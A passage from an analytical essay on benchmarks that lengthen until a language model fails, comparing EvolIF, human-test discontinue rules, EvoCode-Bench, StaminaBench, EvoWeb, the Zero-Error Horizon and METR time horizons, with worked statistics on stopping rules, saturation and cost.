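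It is not certain which constraints these conversations contained. Yang's discussion refers to a changing set, but the graph's caption names the version with three constraints that are given at the start and never change. If the caption is right, training on changing instructions also helped models retain fixed ones. Listing the active constraints just before the reply would explain this, since the model no longer has to find them far back in the conversation. Yang doesn't test the list and the reinforcement learning separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

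The result still shows that a steep decline over 30 turns isn't inevitable. The same underlying models lost 16 to 33 points before training and about 3 afterwards. Later turns may therefore be much harder for one model than for another, and developers can reduce the difference through training. Evaluators can't rely on rising difficulty to stop every future model in a self-extending session.

It is less certain how far the improvement extends. The training conversations and the comparison both end at turn 30, although SEQUOR continues to turn 50, and all the models come from one family. On SysBench, which tests whether models keep following a system prompt, the trained Qwen3-4B's score still fell from 76.8% to 64.2% over only five turns, while the original's fell from 70.5% to 52.3%.

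Accuracy can also be steady but low. The trained Qwen3-4B's accuracy barely declined as conversations got longer, but it fully succeeded on only 57.4% of turns across SEQUOR, so it would still fail often in a long session.

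## Which other tests continue until the model fails?

### Discontinue rules in human tests

Psychologists used tests of this kind long before language models existed. In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits for the person to repeat, and the strings get longer until the person has failed a set number of them. *Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests* (Chen, Brinchmann and Braeken, 2025) uses "progressive test" for a test whose questions get steadily harder, and "discontinue rule" for the rule that ends it.

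Eight of the ten main subtests in the WISC-V, a widely used intelligence test for children, can end early after a run of errors. In Picture Span, the child recalls longer and longer sequences of pictures. Block Design has 13 questions but ends after two errors in a row. Similarities has 23 and ends after three, the same number as EvolIF's default patience.

These rules are based on an idealised test called a Guttman scale, in which anyone who fails a question would also fail every harder one. Someone who scored 3 out of 6 must then have answered the first three questions correctly and the last three incorrectly, so the examiner could stop at the first error without losing information. Real people slip on easy questions and guess hard ones correctly, so most practical rules allow several errors. Stopping early still saves time, since a full WISC session can take two hours, and spares the child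 a long run of discouraging questions.

Stopping early can lower a score but never raise it, because unseen questions earn no points. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on a vocabulary test that 209 Norwegian six-year-olds had taken. The test has 12 blocks of 12 words and ends after a block with eight or more errors. Rescoring the results as if four errors in a block were enough to end it cut the median number of questions from 108 to 72, but the median child lost 15 points and one child lost 39.

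The children chose each answer from four pictures, so guessing would produce about nine errors in a block of 12 words. The eight-error rule therefore stops children who are doing little better than guessing, whereas the four-error rule can stop a child who has just got eight words right.

This kind of rescoring can only apply a stricter rule, because nobody knows how the children would have answered the questions they never saw. EvolIF has the same limitation, as you can't tell from a run with a patience of 3 what would have happened with a patience of 4.

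In simulations, *Effects of Discontinue Rules on Psychometric Properties of Test Scores* (von Davier, Cho and Pan, 2025) found that estimates of ability were most biased when the scorer counted unseen questions as wrong, as testers do in practice. The bias matters less for comparing people who all took the test under the same rule.

Test publishers rarely explain how they chose their rules. The WISC-V manual does give its criteria. The rule had to change fewer than 5% of scores, shift the average by no more than 2 points and keep a rank correlation of at least 0.98 with the unadjusted scores. Chen and colleagues point out that the manual doesn't justify those thresholds, and that Block Design's rule became more lenient in the fourth edition and stricter again in the fifth. They conclude that a universal rule probably doesn't exist, because a clinical diagnosis needs more accuracy than a quick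 screening.

A discontinue rule is fairly safe in these tests because the remaining questions are harder than the ones the person has just failed. EvolIF's turns are not ordered by difficulty, so a model that has just failed three times might have succeeded on the next request.

### Coding agents that stop at the first failure

A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs programs to carry out a user's requests. Each request in a coding project builds on the agent's earlier code, so an unrepaired bug may make the agent fail later requests too. A bad reply in a chat also stays in the history, but the model can still get the next reply right.

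*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fail-stop rule, equivalent to a patience of 1. It has 26 tasks, each with 5 to 15 requests, and the agent keeps the same workspace and conversation throughout a task. After each request, automatic tests check the new requirements and all earlier ones still in force. The agent receives the next request only if every test passes. Otherwise the task ends, and all remaining requests score zero.

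The case for stopping after a failure is that continuing would test two abilities at once, maintaining a working project and repairing a broken one. If an agent failed its fourth request and then its fifth, the second failure could come from poor maintenance, weak repair or the difficulty of the new request. Shen and colleagues accept that repair matters but want a separate test for it.

The benchmark reports two main scores for 13 agents. The persistent score is the share of requests that the agent passed in at least one of four attempts at the task. The single-request score is how often the agent passed a request when the benchmark first supplied a correct solution to all earlier requests.

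| Agent | Persistent score | Single-request score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.9% | 59.0% | 23.1% |

Opus 4.6 was the best at single requests but third when it had to build on its own work. All but one of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 points higher on single requests. Agents also became less consistent over successive requests. At the first request, all four attempts succeeded in 67% of the cases where at least one did, but by the fifth request this fell to 20%.

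Across all agents, the pass rate in the persistent test fell from 46.7% at the first request to 26.9% at the third and 21.3% at the fifth. The single-request score stayed between 52% and 57% from the third request to the eighth. Shen and colleagues conclude that the state of the agent's own workspace causes much of the decline.

The fail-stop rule would produce a widening gap even without that effect, because an agent can score on the fifth request only if it passed the first four. If an agent had an 80% chance of passing each request, regardless of who wrote the earlier code, its single-request score would stay at 80%. Its persistent score on the fifth request would be only 33% in a single attempt.

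The published pass rates also show that the risk of failing didn't rise over the first five requests. All 26 tasks have at least five requests, so the rates for these requests all cover the same tasks. About 53% of agents failed at the first request. Among the agents that continued, the risk was about 24% per request for the next two and 11% for the two after that. Weak agents drop out first, which lowers the risk among those that remain, so these figures don't rule out damage from the agents' own code either.

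Shen and colleagues also report that 57.0% of the failures in the persistent test were on requests that the agent could solve from a correct workspace. If that count includes requests that the agent never reached, it has the same problem as the gap between the scores. A fairer comparison would use only requests that the agent reached, each tested from both the agent's own workspace and the correct one.

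### Coding agents that can try again

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also ends a session when the agent fails, but its sessions can be much longer. It has an agent build a small server that stores records and answers queries about them, then change it 100 times. In one session, the server holds data for a coffee business. For a single request, the agent must add a field for how customers want their coffee ground, rename the weight field, allow longer country names, record the last delivery date and count the batches of coffee.

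As in EvolIF, the requests and the marking come from the same record. A program stores the design the server should have, applies each change to it, and generates tests from the result. The tests contact the server from outside, so the agent can organise its code in any way. Sobal and colleagues stopped at 100 changes, but only computing power limits the number. An agent that passes everything scores 101, because the original server counts as a turn.

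Seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files, attempted the same 20 scenarios. Each model used several harnesses, the programs that give it tools and manage its conversation history. Without a second chance, GLM-5 with the Mini-SWE harness did best, passing 6.2 turns on average. Kimi K2.5 averaged 3.8 with its best harness, and three of the models averaged less than one turn with every harness they used.

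The tests are very strict. One agent's server rounded an average to 586.84 when the tests expected 586.8433, which failed the turn. Many other failures were clear violations of the instructions, such as accepting an empty value in a field that must never be empty.

In the main experiment, the agent could retry each failed turn twice and received detailed error messages. With this help, GLM-5 reached 57.0 turns using the OpenCode harness, up from 4.5 without retries. Most of the gain came from the error messages, since the agent passed only 10.7 turns when it could retry but was told just that something had failed.

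This rule and EvolIF's patience of 3 both end a session after three failed attempts in a row. In StaminaBench, all three attempts are at the same request, and the agent can't move on until it has fixed the problem, whereas in EvolIF the user moves on regardless and never mentions the failure. StaminaBench with retries therefore measures how well an agent repairs its work when it knows what is wrong. A user could tell it that only after testing the software carefully.

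The harness affected the results almost as much as the model did. GLM-5 averaged 57.0 turns with OpenCode but only 15.1 with Mini-SWE, where Qwen3.5-122B had the highest average, 33.1. Some sessions ended for reasons that had little to do with programming. Agents trying to restart their server sometimes shut down their own harness by mistake, in 11 of 20 scenarios for one combination of model and harness. OpenHands, another harness, raises an error when an agent sends the same message four times. That error made every later request fail and ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 scenarios.

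Twenty scenarios are also too few to tell similar models apart. GLM-5 averaged 57.0 turns with OpenCode, not significantly better than Qwen3.5-122B's 39.4, and repeating the test on the same scenarios could change an average by 6 or 7 turns.

Cost limits session length in practice, and a better agent costs more to test because its sessions last longer. One run of GLM-5 through the 20 scenarios used 4.5 billion input tokens. Sobal and colleagues estimate that the same number would cost about 13,600 US dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22,700 with GPT-5.5, so they left out the leading closed models.

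### Running every request and choosing the rule afterwards

EvoWeb, from October 2026, has agents build 32 web applications through ten requests each, and continues through all ten even if the agent does badly. Nukrai and colleagues then calculate from the results when different users would have given up. One request, for example, is for a button that pins a link to the top of its group, and unpinning the link should return it to its old position. After each request except the first, a second AI agent opens the application in a browser and runs five tests: three of the new feature, one of how it works with an earlier feature, and one repeated from an earlier request. Each test is scored 0, ½ or 1, and the request's accuracy is the average.

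A user with tolerance threshold t continues only while every request so far has an accuracy of at least t. If aᵣ is the accuracy of request r and there are R requests, the value that this user receives is

Q(t) = (1/R) × sum of aᵣ over the requests the user reaches

The main score, called the Grade, is the average of Q(t) over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

Suppose an application has three requests with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0.

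| User's threshold | Requests reached | Q(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 3 | (0.8 + 0.6 + 1.0)/3 = 0.80 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | (0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.47 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 0.8/3 = 0.27 |

The Grade weights each value by the width of its range, which gives 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.63. A quicker way to calculate it is to multiply each accuracy by the lowest accuracy before it (or by 1 for the first request) and average the results. Here that gives (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.6)/3, also about 0.63.

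The shortcut shows that early mistakes lower the Grade more than late ones. An agent that scores 0.5 on one of ten requests and 1 on the rest gets a Grade of 0.50 if the 0.5 comes first and 0.95 if it comes last, although its average accuracy is the same.

Since every request runs anyway, anyone can choose a threshold afterward and calculate its result from the same data. Nukrai and colleagues report the Grade and the scores at both extreme thresholds. At a threshold of 0, the user never leaves, so the score is average accuracy. At a threshold of 1, the user leaves after the first imperfect request, which is a fail-stop rule, although that request still earns partial credit.

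| Model | Grade | Fail-stop score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.208 | 0.897 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.684 | 0.164 | 0.854 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.133 | 0.848 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.503 | 0.173 | 0.774 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.069 | 0.708 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest Grades of the 14 models. Their Grades differ by only 0.010, too little to rank them, because repeated runs of the same model can differ by more than that.

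Qwen3.8 ranked ninth by Grade but second by the fail-stop score. Nukrai and colleagues present this as evidence that rankings depend on the assumed tolerance. This evidence is weak because Qwen3.8's lead over Kimi K3 on the fail-stop score is only about three perfect requests out of 320, and each model ran only once. A fail-stop score ignores most of what happened in these runs, so luck affects it a lot.

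Marking errors are another problem for a fail-stop score. Nukrai and colleagues had people check 300 of the browser tests. The automatic judge agreed with them on 204 (96%) of the 212 tests they considered full passes. If the judge's errors were independent, it would pass a perfect agent on all five tests of a request about 83% of the time, and on all nine follow-up requests only about 18% of the time. The Grade is less sensitive to these errors, since one wrongly failed test lowers a request's accuracy to 0.8 and only the least tolerant users leave.

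The Grade still assumes that users leave for good as soon as one request falls below their threshold. It averages over how bad a failure must be to make users leave, whereas EvolIF's patience setting controls how many failures in a row it takes. The Grade also gives every threshold the same weight, a choice that Nukrai and colleagues call a convention.

Running every request is again open to the objection that it mixes repair with preservation, but EvoWeb's repeated tests help to separate the two. When the judge repeated earlier tests, applications still passed 94.8% of those they had passed before and did better on 29.0% of those they had failed outright, although the agent never learned that anything was wrong. Some of these changes may come from inconsistent judging, but they suggest that agents repair some faults while working on other features, which a fail-stop test could not detect.

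The method needs a fixed number of requests because Q(t) divides by the total, and a user with a threshold of 0 accepts anything and would never leave. An open-ended version could leave out the most tolerant users. If the lowest threshold were 0.3, for example, the session could end at the first request with an accuracy below 0.3, and the score could be the average number of requests that users accepted.

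*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026) also runs every request. Its benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 real Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation but keeps the code from the previous one, so an agent can face bugs it introduced earlier without seeing its earlier messages. EvoWeb, EvoCode-Bench and StaminaBench preserve both the code and the messages, although a harness may shorten a long history.

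### Problems that grow

A test can also make the problem larger instead of adding turns. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measures the largest size at which a model makes no error, and calls it the Zero-Error Horizon. If Tₙ is the set of all problems up to size n and C is the set that the model answers correctly, then

horizon = the largest n for which every problem in Tₙ is in C

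For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. A horizon of 126 means that the model got every product from 1 × 1 to 126 × 126 right and at least one product involving 127 wrong. These are the results for GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model:

| Task | Horizon | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two whole numbers | 126 | 127 × 82, answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 |
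| Deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s | 4 characters | 11000, answered odd |
| Checking whether brackets are balanced | 10 characters | An unbalanced string of 11, answered balanced |
| Finding the fewest colours for a network so that linked points differ | 4 points | A network that needs 2 colours, answered 3 |

The model had to answer directly, without written reasoning or a calculator. But Sato found that even the thinking version of GPT-5.2 often got a similar bracket problem wrong in the ordinary chat interface.

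Each problem is a separate prompt, so the test isn't a session, and the model's earlier mistakes can't affect its later answers. As in a fail-stop session, though, one error sets the result. The test includes every problem up to the horizon rather than a sample, so a horizon of 126 for multiplication requires 15,876 correct answers, while a horizon of 4 for strings of 0s and 1s requires 30.

Horizons for different tasks therefore aren't comparable, and they also grow by different amounts when a model improves. If a model has the same small chance of error on every problem, halving that chance would double the average length of a fail-stop session. It would raise the typical horizon for multiplication by only about 41%, because the number of multiplications grows with the square of the size. It would add about one character to the horizon for strings, because the number of strings doubles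 with each extra character.

Sato argues that the horizon doesn't become obsolete because it has no upper limit. Any fixed range, such as products up to 50 × 50, eventually becomes so easy that it no longer separates good models. The choice of range can also mislead, since two models may look equally good on products up to 20 × 20 but very different up to 99 × 99. The horizon doesn't require choosing a range. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42.

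The claim about obsolescence has an exception. A model that uses a calculator may have an infinite horizon for multiplication, as Sato acknowledges, and the measure then can't distinguish it from any other model that does the same.

The measure is also unstable. If a model has a horizon of 100 and a slightly altered version makes one mistake at size 10, the new version's horizon drops to 9. Sato sees this as useful in an alarm for safety-critical work, where a single careless error can matter, but it is a disadvantage for ranking models. Qwen2.5-3B had a lower horizon than the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B (15 against 20), although it got more products right overall. Qwen2.5-14B's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 depending on the wording of the prompt.

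*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses problems that can grow without limit, but it measures the share of correct answers instead of looking for the first error. Its benchmark, NPPC, has 25 types of NP-complete problem. A program can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but no known method finds answers quickly in every case. One example is planning a route through a list of cities that stays within a given total distance. Adding cities makes a route much harder to find, but checking one remains easy. The model has to produce the route itself, so it can't score by guessing whether one exists.

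Yang and colleagues call the NPPC benchmark "ever-scaling". By increasing its difficulty, they reduced the performance of the leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to below 10%. As the problems became harder, the models used more tokens at first, then fewer. Nobody seems to have published which of NPPC's difficulty levels later models have passed.

One reason to use NP-complete problems is that a model that can run code could solve easier problems, such as sorting a list, at almost any size. This protection is limited, because the model could also run existing programs that solve many of the large NP-complete problems that arise in practice, though it would still fail on the hardest instances.

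### How much the rule changes the result

| Test | What grows | What ends a run | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISC-V Similarities | Difficulty of the questions | Three errors in a row | Points earned before stopping |
| EvolIF | The conversation | Three failed turns in a row | Turns lasted, successes and stability |
| EvoCode-Bench | The project and its requirements | The first failed request | Share of requests passed in the best of four attempts |
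| StaminaBench | The server and its requirements | A failed request, after any retries | Turns passed |
| EvoWeb | The web application | The tenth request | Average over users' thresholds |
| BOBA | The project | The 20th request | Share of chains completed |
| Zero-Error Horizon | The size of the problem | The first size with an error | Largest size without an error |
| NPPC | The size of the problem | The highest level the tester chooses | Accuracy at each level |

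A session's length can depend heavily on the stopping rule. In the ten-turn session used earlier to explain EvolIF's scores, the model succeeded at turns 1, 2, 4 and 7. The session lasts all ten turns with a patience of 3, but a fail-stop rule would end it at turn 3, the first failure.

EvoWeb's method gives 0.2 if each turn either passes or fails, because every user with a threshold above 0 leaves after turn 3. Averaging over thresholds then adds nothing to the fail-stop rule. If each failed reply met three of its four constraints and scored 0.75, the Grade would be 0.71. Averaging over thresholds therefore affects the score only when replies can earn partial credit, which EvolIF records but EvoCode-Bench and StaminaBench do not use in their main scores.

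Only a new run could show how the model would have done with StaminaBench's retries. A retry lets the model replace its failed answer before the next request, so everything after turn 3 might have been different.

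## Does lengthening the session keep a benchmark from saturating?

Jia and colleagues argue that it does. Better models get longer and more demanding conversations, so EvolIF should remain "a persistent challenge for advanced models". In the preprint, Jia and colleagues called this "self-scaling difficulty". The argument needs five premises:

- The score has no maximum.
- Test makers can always write another turn.
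- Later turns still separate strong models.
- Evaluators can afford the sessions.
- Training can't make the task trivial.

EvolIF's test makers can always write another turn, and later turns can separate strong models as long as those models still fail occasionally. Whether the score has a maximum depends on which score evaluators report. The sessions also cost more to run as models improve. The premise about training is probably false for the constraints EvolIF uses now.

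### Which scores have a maximum

Session length has no upper limit, and Jia and colleagues list EvolIF's number of turns as "+∞" in their comparison with other benchmarks. But their recommended summary score is stability, which can't exceed 100%. If failures were independent, a model that failed 5% of its turns would have a stability of about 95%, and one that failed 2% would have about 98%, even though the second model's sessions would be about 15 times as long with a patience of 3. Stability scores would bunch near the top, as IFEval scores have, so only the endurance scores can keep rising.

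Marking errors can also limit endurance. With a patience of 1 and a checker that wrongly fails 2% of correct replies at random, a model that really fails one turn in 200 would last about 40 turns, and one that fails one in 1,000 would last about 48. Even a perfect model would average only 50, so very good models would have similar scores. A higher patience raises this limit unless the checker keeps repeating the same error.

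### Why open-ended sessions can separate strong models

A fixed test records fewer failures as models improve. Two models that each fail only a handful of turns in the whole test are hard to rank, even if one fails twice as often as the other. A session that continues until the first failure always produces one failure, however good the model is.

The table compares two ways of testing a pair of models, one of which fails half as often as the other. The fixed test has 150 sessions of 30 turns, about the size of EvolIF's published scripts, and counts the failed turns. The open-ended test has 150 sessions with a patience of 1 and measures their average length. Failures are independent in both.

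| Failure rates | Expected gap, fixed test | Expected gap, open-ended test | Average open-ended sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 9.0 standard errors | 5.6 standard errors | 10 and 20 turns |
| 1% and 0.5% | 2.7 | 5.5 | 100 and 200 turns |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.9 | 5.5 | 1,000 and 2,000 turns |

The fixed test is better for the weak models because it gives each of them more turns. But it barely separates the strongest pair, which the open-ended test separates as clearly as before. The open-ended test would have this advantage even if later turns were no harder than earlier ones, though Jia and colleagues suggest they are harder. The models only have to fail occasionally, although it may take a great many turns to produce a failure.

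### Extending a script without starting again

At the rate Jia and colleagues estimate, extending all 150 scripts to 1,000 turns would cost only about 230 US dollars, and reviewers would have roughly 2,900 flagged messages to read.

Earlier results would also remain valid if the scripts were lengthened, because a session that ended at turn 12 would have ended there with a longer script too. Only sessions that reached the end of their scripts would need new turns. In the first version of EvolIF, nearly 20% of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's sessions were still running at turn 25, while the mid-ranking models had almost none left. If the scripts had stopped there, extending them would have required resuming fewer than ten of the 50 sessions for each of the top two models and hardly any for the rest. Replacing the questions in a fixed test to make it harder would have required running all ten models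 again from the beginning.

To resume a session, though, evaluators need its full text and access to the same version of the model. Jia and colleagues tested dated versions, such as the GPT-5 release of 7 August 2025, which a developer can withdraw at any time. GPT-4.1, which judges emotion, style and the reader's age, could also be withdrawn, and a different judge would then have to mark the added turns. If the scripts leak into training data, resuming old sessions no longer reduces the number of runs, because every model would need new runs on new scripts.

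Evaluators can sometimes avoid reruns with fixed tests as well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. That is less than a fifth of the possible combinations, so most of the models had never taken most of the tests. The method gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, then finds the values that best fit

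score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. When a harder benchmark appears, evaluators have to run some models on both the old and new benchmarks, but they can keep the old results for the weakest models.

This approach still needs someone to produce the harder benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also warn that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models do well on them yet. Specialisation is also lost when capability is reduced to a single number. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images. EvolIF avoids these problems by comparing models on the same scripts, as long as evaluators have the resources to let the sessions run.

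### How a turn limit brings the ceiling back

Sessions become very long if difficulty levels off, which could easily happen in EvolIF because no reply ever has to meet more than 12 constraints. Training can also flatten the rise in failures, as the StateIF results showed over 30 turns. Evaluators would then need a turn limit, and with a patience of 3 even a generous one would hide most of the difference between good models. These figures again assume independent failures:

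| Failure rate | Average length without a limit | Average length with a limit of 200 turns | Sessions that reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,110 turns | 183 turns | 84% |
| 5% | 8,420 | 198 | 98% |
| 2% | 127,550 | 199.8 | 99.8% |

With 150 sessions, the gap between the last two models would be only about 1.5 standard errors, so a test of this size probably couldn't rank them by session length, which is saturation in the ordinary sense.

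The models in the EvolIF experiments were far from this point. Their failures clustered, which ended sessions much sooner than the formula predicts. But a model that failed less often and recovered more easily could reach a 200-turn limit in most of its sessions.

Lowering the patience would help more than raising the limit. With a patience of 1, the models that fail 5% and 2% of their turns would last 20 and 50 turns on average. Evaluators can calculate these lengths from sessions they have already run with a patience of 3. However, random marking errors would have a greater effect.

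They could also count failures instead of measuring length. In 150 sessions of up to 200 turns, one model would fail about 1,500 turns and the other about 600, a clear difference. But at that point almost every session has the same length, so the benchmark works like a fixed 200-turn test.

### What long sessions cost

A language model normally rereads the whole conversation before each reply. Suppose every turn adds 800 tokens, counting both the message and the reply. The conversation contains 800 tokens after turn 1, 1,600 after turn 2 and 16,000 after turn 20. Adding these up gives the approximate number of input tokens for a session of n turns:

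800 × n(n + 1)/2

This slightly overstates the input because it includes each new reply, which is output when the model writes it. Doubling the length of a session roughly quadruples the total. The last column uses the price Jia and colleagues give for GPT-4.1, $2 per million input tokens, and excludes the cost of the replies.

| Turns per session | Input tokens per session | Cost of 150 sessions |
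|---|---|---|
| 20 | 168,000 | $50 |
| 200 | 16 million | $4,800 |
| 1,110 | 493 million | $148,000 |

A model that fails 10% of its turns independently, with a patience of 3, averages 1,110 turns per session. A session of that length ends with 888,000 tokens in the conversation, which nearly fills a one-million-token context window. About a third of this model's sessions would run past 1,250 turns and no longer fit.

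The real cost of testing such a model would be higher still, because session lengths vary widely and a session twice the average length costs about four times as much as an average one. If the context window were large enough for every session, the average cost would be about double the figure in the table, bringing the full set to nearly $300,000. Writing the user's messages would cost about $260.

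Prompt caching reduces the bill. The provider stores its processing of the earlier text, so the model doesn't have to process it from scratch at every turn. EvolIF conversations suit this because each turn only adds text to the end. If reading a stored token cost a tenth of the normal price, the input for a 200-turn session would cost about $3.50 instead of $32. Caching doesn't change what the test measures, since the model still has the full conversation. It doesn't enlarge the context window either, and the cost of rereading still grows with the square of the conversation's length.

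Summarising old turns solves both problems but changes the test, because the result would also depend on the summary. If the model saw only a summary and the last few turns, about 10,000 tokens in total, a 1,110-turn session would need about 11 million input tokens instead of 493 million and could continue without ever filling the window. But if the summary left out the rule that playground replies must start with "kids", the model would fail that rule because it could no longer see it. If the summary listed every constraint in force, the model would need to remember much less, and remembering is part of what EvolIF is meant to test. Such a summary could also leave out the model's earlier mistakes.

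What the session tests therefore depends on who writes the summary. If the model writes its own, it must still keep track of the constraints, so the session tests how well it keeps notes. This may be closer to how some products handle long conversations, but the scores wouldn't be comparable with those from sessions that keep the full history. If the evaluator instead supplied a correct summary from the script's record, each turn would be close to a single-turn test.

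### Training against the generator

Jia and colleagues criticise tests with prewritten templates because models become "overly optimized to the test set over time". A generator protects against one form of this, since a model can't memorise answers to messages that don't exist yet. But a developer can run the same generator to produce training data. Jia and colleagues released their code, and they estimate a price that works out to about $1,550 for a million user messages.

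Marking would also take little work, because programs check nine of the 12 constraint groups. A developer could use those programs to reward correct replies in reinforcement learning. New scripts would differ in topic and wording but contain the same kinds of constraint, so a model trained this way could last longer on EvolIF without getting better at meeting requirements outside the 12 groups.

Models have already overfitted to IFEval's constraint types, which is why IFBench introduced new ones. The much lower scores on ComplexIF, which uses those newer types, are consistent with overfitting but may have other causes. None of these benchmarks is self-extending, so they provide only indirect evidence about EvolIF. They do show that a fixed list of checkable constraints gives developers a clear target, and adding turns to the conversation doesn't add constraints to that list.

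Exact keyword counts separated the ten models most, but they are also the group most vulnerable to saturation. If other developers trained their models to count keywords as well as GPT-5 does, much of the difference in session length might disappear. A model that could run code would have an even easier solution, because it could count words and check capitals before replying. Sato's Zero-Error Horizon has the same weakness when a model can use a calculator.

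Some of what a model learned in training would be useful elsewhere, just as the benefits of StateIF training carried over to SEQUOR. Evaluators could test for such transfer in EvolIF by keeping a few constraint groups secret. If a model lasted 200 turns with the public groups and 20 with secret ones of similar difficulty, its endurance would depend heavily on familiar constraints.

### METR's time horizon

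METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also uses a scale with no upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert, and the agent may be much faster. METR has skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, runs the agent six times on every task, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

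A horizon can be any number of hours, but METR can measure it well only if the test includes tasks of about that length. If an agent passes nearly all the tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest ones, where there are no results to locate the crossing point.

METR (2026) expanded its task set in January 2026 to keep up with improving models. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take at least eight hours grew from 14 to 31. This made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a progress report by METR (2026) soon described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

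The effects of saturation were visible in later time-horizon estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

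METR's latest update is from 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on the update, says models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR has extended its scale by adding much longer tasks, but it now relies less on measured human times because most of the completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

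EvolIF can extend its range far more easily, because a new message costs a fraction of a cent and nobody has to spend a week measuring its difficulty. But METR's experience shows that even a scale with no upper limit can stop distinguishing between models if the best ones never fail its tasks. A self-extending session likewise needs turns that the best models sometimes fail.

Difficulty also doesn't necessarily rise steadily with length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, a model that lasts 200 turns may be only slightly better than one that lasts 100 if the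 extra turns contain nothing new.

### What would make later turns harder

METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. It wants tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another problem. By this standard, a long EvolIF session is largely a collection of short tasks. Each topic has its own instruction, so a user could discuss the playground and the restaurant in separate conversations without changing what either reply must contain.

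Constraints that span topics would make the requirements for one topic depend on another. The user might ask for as many paragraphs in the restaurant description as there are bullet points in the playground list. If the user later cut the list from 12 points to 9, the next version of the description would need 9 paragraphs, even if the message didn't mention the change. The number of pairs that could be linked grows from 10 with five topics to 190 with 20. In the preprint, Jia and colleagues planned to explore interactions between topics, but the conference version lists other next steps, including tool use and personalisation.

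A program could still mark these replies, because the script records the current number of bullet points. That number is also the same for every model, which makes it fairer than a link to the model's own earlier text. If a reply had to avoid every word in the playground song, a model that had written a long song would face a harder request than one with a short song. The generator would also need to check that a valid reply exists, since linked topics can conflict in more ways.

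Test makers could introduce the linked constraints only after turn 30. Weaker models' results would remain valid because their sessions ended before then, and every model that got further would face the same new requests.

Adding more constraint groups would be simpler. If a model met each constraint 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them in about 89% of replies with 12 constraints but only 61% of replies with 50. This can keep a test difficult for longer, but a single message with 50 constraints could do the same without the earlier conversation.

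Steadily rising difficulty would also shorten sessions. Suppose a model's chance of failing is 0.1% at turn 1, 0.2% at turn 2 and so on, and the first failure ends the session. The model would last about 39 turns on average, and a model with half that risk at every turn would last about 56. If the chance of failing stayed at 0.1% and 0.05%, the averages would be 1,000 and 2,000. The gap between the models would be much smaller with rising difficulty, but session lengths would also vary less. With 150 sessions per model, the gap would be about 5.5 standard errors in either case, so rising difficulty would let evaluators separate the two models equally well with only a few per cent of the turns.

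Tasks that require judgment may stay difficult for longer than any of these constraints. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations its researchers could use, and that the staff considered none of them good enough. But people had to score those designs. In a self-extending session, someone would have to score each reply before the conversation could continue, and the best models would need the most scoring.

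## When is a fixed-length or single-turn benchmark the better choice?

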